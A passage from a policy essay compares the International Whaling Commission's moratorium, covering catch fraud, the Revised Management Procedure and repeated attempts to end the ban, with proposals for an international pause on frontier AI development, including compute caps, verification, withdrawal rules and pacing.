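Before the moratorium, the IWC set its quotas partly from catch reports that were badly wrong. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that the Soviet Union killed 534,204 whales in the twentieth century and did not report 178,811 of them, a third, to the IWC. In 1961 its fleets killed 9,619 humpbacks south of New Zealand and reported 302, according to gCaptain's *The Soviets hunted whales to the brink of extinction*. They also killed 762 North Pacific right whales and reported 11. Those kills help explain why so few remain. The true numbers came out only after the Cold War, from records that Soviet scientists had kept.

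The fraud was easy because Soviet factory ships could legally hunt whales in the Antarctic, and the only inspectors on board worked for the Soviet government. An outsider who saw whales on a ship's deck would still have had to know which species the crew had killed, and how many, to catch it cheating.

Honest governments also had trouble counting their catches. Portugal reported 66 sperm whales caught in the Azores in 1980, while a local newspaper counted 144. The Committee for Whaling Statistics printed the newspaper's figure because the official one probably left out some of the islands.

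A limit of zero removes much of this difficulty. When all commercial whaling is illegal, one working factory ship or one cargo of fresh whale meat is evidence of a breach, and nobody has to count the catch. The IWC's catch table lists no more than 22 illegal kills by members in any year since 1986. It includes only the cases that governments reported, so the real number may well be higher. Still, it would be much harder to hide a whaling fleet the size of the old Soviet one from satellites, customs officers and Greenpeace than it was to understate that fleet's catch.

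The advantage disappears wherever an exemption applies. In Norway or Japan, a whale on deck is not by itself evidence of a violation, so inspectors again have to count, measure and trace the catch. Governments keep DNA registers to match meat on sale to a legally killed whale, but the Environmental Investigation Agency reports problems with these too.

### How a temporary halt became permanent

The moratorium's review clause set a deadline of 1990. That year, the IWC's Scientific Committee reported that whalers could safely hunt some stocks under quotas. The IWC's member countries declined to reopen the hunt until they had a better way to set and enforce limits. The committee then developed the Revised Management Procedure.

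The procedure uses only past catches and survey counts, whereas its 1974 predecessor also needed an estimate of maximum sustainable yield. It lowers the catch limit when the counts are uncertain, and sets it at zero if a stock appears to be below 54 per cent of its unhunted size. Scientists tested the procedure on simulated whale populations over a hundred years, deliberately giving it wrong data to see whether the whales would survive.

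The members accepted the procedure but wanted an inspection scheme before setting any quotas, and they have never agreed on one. The delays outraged the whaling countries, and the chairman of the Scientific Committee resigned in protest.

People who follow the IWC disagree about whose fault this was. Perry, in *Is the International Whaling Commission a ‘zombie’ organisation that should be disbanded?*, blames the whaling countries for refusing a transparent scheme with observers approved by the IWC. Herzog and Parson put more weight on anti-whaling members, who kept blocking any change regardless of what the scientists reported. Both accounts are partly right. It was reasonable to demand independent inspectors after the Soviet revelations, especially since the new procedure depends on accurate records of past catches. But several governments would have voted against commercial whaling even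 with an inspector on every boat. In 2010 the IWC's chair proposed a compromise that would have allowed limited catches for ten years under international control, and the members could not agree on that either.

Herzog and Parson offer a useful way to understand the deadlock. They sort moratoria by what the supporters want:

- A risk-management moratorium suspends an activity while people study its dangers and work out how to control them. In July 1974 a committee of American scientists asked colleagues to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Researchers met in February 1975 and allowed most of the work to resume under safety rules.
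- A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think the activity is wrong in itself. They would prefer a complete ban, and no safety rule will satisfy them.
- A bargaining moratorium stops governments from doing something provocative while they negotiate, as when nuclear powers suspended weapons tests during talks on a test ban.

Herzog and Parson describe whaling as a mixture of risk management and principled conflict. Some governments voted for the moratorium in 1982 because the data were poor and stocks were collapsing, and others because they thought killing whales was wrong. Paragraph 10(e) promised a scientific review, which suited the first group, whose votes the proposal needed to pass. Once the science improved, governments worried only about risk had less reason to keep the ban, but those opposed to whaling on principle could keep it in place with a quarter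 of the votes. Herzog and Parson observe that these governments still argued in terms of risk, questioning the committee's methods or the enforcement of quotas.

The same thing happened with the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea, another of their cases. Governments adopted a voluntary halt in the 1980s to wait for a scientific assessment. An expert panel worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm, but governments banned dumping anyway in 1993. In both cases the review mattered less than the change in what governments were willing to defend. But even the countries most attached to dumping eventually gave it up, so the halt could become a formal ban. The committed whaling countries never gave in, and the whaling moratorium is still formally a provisional catch limit awaiting modification.

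### Attempts to end it

In August 2024 Peter Bridgewater, a former chair of the IWC, and three co-authors argued in *Nature* that the IWC had outlived its usefulness. They called the moratorium a huge achievement but thought the organisation had done little for whales since. They wrote that national governments should manage whaling themselves and that whale populations could be monitored under another treaty, the Convention on Migratory Species.

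More than 30 conservation groups replied in the statement that OceanCare published. Their best argument is legal. The Convention on Migratory Species requires its members to protect endangered animals from hunting, but Iceland, Japan, Russia and the United States are not members, Norway has reservations for several whale species, and Denmark's membership doesn't cover Greenland. The convention would therefore apply to almost none of today's whaling. CITES covers only trade, and whalers sell most of their meat domestically. Closing the IWC would also end the moratorium, which, as Perry points out, still prevents other member countries from starting a commercial hunt.

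The groups are less persuasive on what else the IWC has done. Much of their evidence consists of workshops, databases and strategies, with little about how many whales these have saved. Perry does give one measurable result. After the IWC asked Japan in 1990 to reduce its hunt of Dall's porpoises, the catch fell from a high of 40,000 in 1988 to an average of under 15,000 over the next decade. Even so, the IWC's main success is decades old, as Bridgewater and his co-authors fairly point out, but that isn't a good reason to abolish the body that keeps the moratorium in force.

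The latest challenge came from inside the IWC, at its meeting in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Norway's chief delegate opened by attacking the IWC as an example of how not to run an organisation. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. On the last day Grenada, which was not a co-sponsor, withdrew the text, as Elizabeth Claire Alberts reported for Mongabay. The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary failed again at the same meeting.

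The Antiguan text would not have lifted the moratorium by itself, because IWC resolutions are not binding. Its supporters may have hoped to show that opinion was moving their way, but they gave up without a vote.

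## How far the whaling case applies to a pause on AI

Supporters of an AI pause seldom, if ever, cite the whaling moratorium. Herzog and Parson studied it as a precedent for another new technology, climate engineering.

### The precedents that pause proposals use

Most proposals draw their precedents from arms control. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) uses nuclear non-proliferation as the model for banning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it also combines binding duties with inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from five security agreements. The survey in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also lists bodies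 for civil aviation, climate science and particle physics. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) turns to the International Criminal Court. Other writers mention human cloning or the phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

Arms control treaties are a sensible precedent for a pause on AI because they deal with security threats and some use inspectors, but they offer little guidance on stopping a commercial activity. The CFC ban did stop one, though manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Governments halted commercial whaling over the industry's objections and then had to deal with the consequences for forty years.

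*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), is the most detailed text to compare with the whaling moratorium. The institute believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The draft treaty would ban any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) of more than 10²⁴ operations, or a trillion trillion, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about three times the proposed maximum, so developers would have to go back to smaller runs. People could keep using the larger models that already exist.

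### Who has to agree

Of the 25 governments that voted for the moratorium in 1982, 24 had no whaling industry to give up, and they outvoted seven that did. A majority like that would be useless for an AI pause, because the countries building the technology matter most. Leicht writes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that most agreements without the United States would be "a farce", since most of the leading models come from there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

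The draft therefore puts an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, so each country has a veto.

Leicht doubts that any large AI power has a reason to offer terms the others could accept. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger. The whaling case gives little support for that expectation, because the committed whaling states were never persuaded. American sanctions did influence Japan in the 1980s, but no third country has similar leverage over the United States or China. If those two agreed to a halt, they could put similar pressure on all other countries, particularly by restricting the supply of chips.

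### Opting out

The moratorium has survived Norway's objection, Iceland's reservation and Japan's departure because whales can recover while a few countries keep hunting. Scher and colleagues believe that a single success in building superintelligence, anywhere, would endanger everyone. If they are right, a pause would have to stop every attempt from succeeding. They point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

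A pause could be useful even if some countries broke it. A country that exceeded a limit on computing would still need chips, researchers and time to build superintelligence, and other countries could respond in the meantime. How long they would have depends on how far away superintelligence is, which nobody knows.

The draft treaty blocks most of the ways that whaling states avoided the moratorium. Amendments take effect once the council agrees on them, and no member has a right to object. A country can leave only after twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Japan's whalers, by contrast, set out the day after Japan's membership ended. A country that left the AI agreement and raced to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres.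 The articles on amendment and withdrawal don't mention reservations, though, so negotiators would have to rule them out or risk a country leaving and rejoining with a reservation, as Iceland did.

These terms might keep a small country in the agreement, but probably not the United States or China. Either could refuse to give up its chips, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal is difficult to prevent. They suggest switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

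The draft also lets the two leaders, the United States and China, veto inspections on their own soil, because inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to catch violations by the other.

### Who would license safety research

Japan could continue whaling under the moratorium because the Convention lets each government license its own nationals to kill whales for research. Under the draft AI agreement, an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would decide on exceptions, subject to American and Chinese vetoes. It could approve them for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars, including training runs above the cap. The agency would see the code and training data before any run of more than 10²² operations, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the run in writing.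 Under a similar system, Japan would have needed permission from countries that opposed its whaling before it could send out its fleet.

The agency would still have to decide what counts as safety research. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A researcher who wants to know how a more capable model behaves may have to build one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open the larger question of under what conditions one secure, closely watched project could safely continue towards human-level AI while everyone else stopped.

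The test that the International Court of Justice applied to Japan's whaling programme in 2014 would help with part of this. The court asked whether the programme's design and scale were reasonable for its stated aims, and Japan lost because it could not show that they were. An AI laboratory could likewise have to explain why an experiment needs 10²⁵ operations and why a smaller run or an existing model wouldn't do.

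But the judgment came more than eight years after Japan's programme began. A court can stop next season's hunt, but it can do much less about a trained model that people have already copied, so the agency would need to apply the test before training starts. The judges also set commercial motives aside. That would be risky for AI, because a company could run a sound safety experiment and end up with a more powerful product. The licence would have to specify what happens to the model afterwards.

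### Counting chips

In some ways chips are easier to count than whales. As Miotti explains, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. The draft would require governments to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and to keep them all in declared buildings.

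Inspectors would lose the simplicity of a zero limit. A working factory ship was evidence of a breach, but a working data centre would not be, because it might be running an existing model for customers. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing. In that respect, a computing cap is closer to the old whaling quotas than to the moratorium.

Inspectors on board did not make those quotas reliable. In Common Dreams' *Obama vs. Whales* (2010), Sidney Holt, who spent 30 years on the IWC's Scientific Committee, says Japanese whalers falsified their catches even with international observers present, by misreporting species, counting two small whales as one large one and luring inspectors away from their posts. An AI company might similarly pass off training as ordinary use, or split one large training run into several small ones. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant monitoring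 built into the chips, but think current technology is too easy to bypass. Until it improves, inspectors would need constant physical access.

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, thinks trying to pause AI is hopeless. He argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that no government will slow down without proof that its rivals have, and that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". He notes that within a year of the United States tightening controls on chip exports, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei's phones. He would rather pursue limits that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal weapons and crisis hotlines.

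Martin and Kelly (2026) disagree in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that outsiders can verify and audit limits on developing the most advanced AI. Amir's comparison with reactors is weaker than it sounds, since inspectors would mostly be checking chips and buildings. His example of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is better, because it shows that a country cut off from foreign chips will learn to make its own. But China was resisting a rival's export controls, and might behave differently under a treaty that bound both sides. The limits Amir prefers are worth having, but none of them would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

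### Why a fixed cap weakens

Killing one whale removes one whale whatever the year, but a given amount of computing produces a more capable model each year because researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three a year.

They also calculate that 16 H100s, the largest group that anyone could keep unmonitored, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. A run at the cap of 10²⁴ would therefore take them nearly two years. If methods kept improving at the same rate, the cap would weaken like this:

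| Years after the cap takes effect | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | about 100 weeks |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 33 weeks |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 11 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | just over a week |

Early in the fifth year, the run would fall below 10²² operations and need no approval. By then, a legal run at the cap would produce a far more capable model than it did at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

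To deal with this, the draft would ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. This is its most intrusive rule, and the whaling moratorium has no equivalent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. They accept that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

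If some research continued despite the ban, the council would have to keep lowering the cap. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately, but only for thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep the change. The whaling moratorium benefits from a voting rule that makes change difficult because its limit is already zero and doesn't need tightening. In an AI pause, the same kind of rule would make it harder to lower a cap that was becoming less effective every year.

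Computing power is also only a stand-in for what a model can do. The drafters would prefer to cap that directly, but nobody can reliably predict it before training. The old blue whale unit was a similarly convenient but poor measure of what needed protecting.

### What would end a pause

The draft agreement has no expiry date. Its members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the council could lift the restrictions, so the United States and China would both have to agree. The drafters suggest several possible conditions for lifting them. One is a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others are agreement among experts that the alignment methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious international project to continue development.

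These are more specific than the review clause in paragraph 10(e), but much vaguer than the Revised Management Procedure, which has a numerical threshold for closing a hunt. Nobody has a comparable number for alignment. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in more capable systems, so some of the evidence for lifting the pause might have to come from models that the pause forbids.

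In Herzog and Parson's terms, the draft is a risk-management moratorium. It could move towards principled conflict, as the whaling ban did. Some supporters may oppose machines smarter than people even if they are safe, and its drafters say leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. A short halt while the United States and China negotiated would be a bargaining moratorium, but the draft allows for a halt lasting decades.

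Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halted AI industry would stay halted for an extremely long time. She argues that people won't forget about the technology if it is so valuable. The whaling ban has lasted 36 years past its review deadline, but hardly anyone wants whale meat, so it is a weak counterexample. Many people would want more capable AI, and governments would face constant pressure to allow it, so lifting the pause too early seems the greater risk.

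### Money and self-interest

By the time of the 1982 vote, whaling was already in steep decline and whale oil had cheaper substitutes. AI investment, by contrast, is growing, and there is no available substitute for what developers hope to build. The Chinese company Alibaba alone has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as an example of the case against a pause.

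They argue that a pause could still be in a state's interest. They model two states, each of which either races for superintelligence or pauses. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. Winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be greater than 1. Pausing is the better choice for a state once C is large enough relative to what it expects to gain from racing. The threshold depends on how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner gains over the loser and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible.

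A simplified calculation with invented odds illustrates this. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one state races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, provided that it avoids catastrophe. With a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15C, or 0.68 − 0.15C, so pausing is better if C is above 1.2. If the risk is 5 per cent, C has to be above 5.2. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the 15 per cent figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, and on whether political leaders believe it.

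When C is very high, both states in the model pause without a deal. When it is low, both race, especially if they are evenly matched. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but race if each expects the other to cheat, so inspections would matter most there. A leader may also pause while a weaker rival races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but they think it is growing as experts and the public become more worried.

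Overhunting hurt every whaling fleet in the long run, but a fleet that held back left more whales for its competitors. Today Norway's hunt does Norwegians no harm. A superintelligence out of control, by contrast, would threaten the country that built it along with everyone else. If American and Chinese leaders believe that, they have a much stronger reason to stop than any whaling government had, but if they don't, they have far more to lose by stopping than whaling governments did.

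### Pacing instead of pausing

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without a general halt. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. These leaders are asking for limits on their own industry, whereas almost every country with a whaling industry voted against the moratorium.

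Pacing has practical advantages. One country can start it without waiting for a treaty, and a government that wanted a pause would need the power to block a training run anyway. Scher and colleagues also expect to build up to their agreement in stages, beginning with measures to share information and build trust.

One objection to waiting to pause AI is that nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous, so rules that depend on testing each one may come too late. The IWC had a similar problem when it set separate quotas for each whale stock. The independent auditors Amodei proposes would be better than inspectors who worked for the whalers' own governments, but they would still have to judge each model on incomplete evidence.

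His proposed wait also implies that companies already use their models to help build new ones. The 2025 draft treaty concentrates on training because its drafters thought existing models could not yet contribute much to AI research. They warned that once AI could do much of that work, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which is much harder to check. If pacing lets AI reach that point, a later pause would need inspections even more intrusive than those governments have so far been unwilling to accept.
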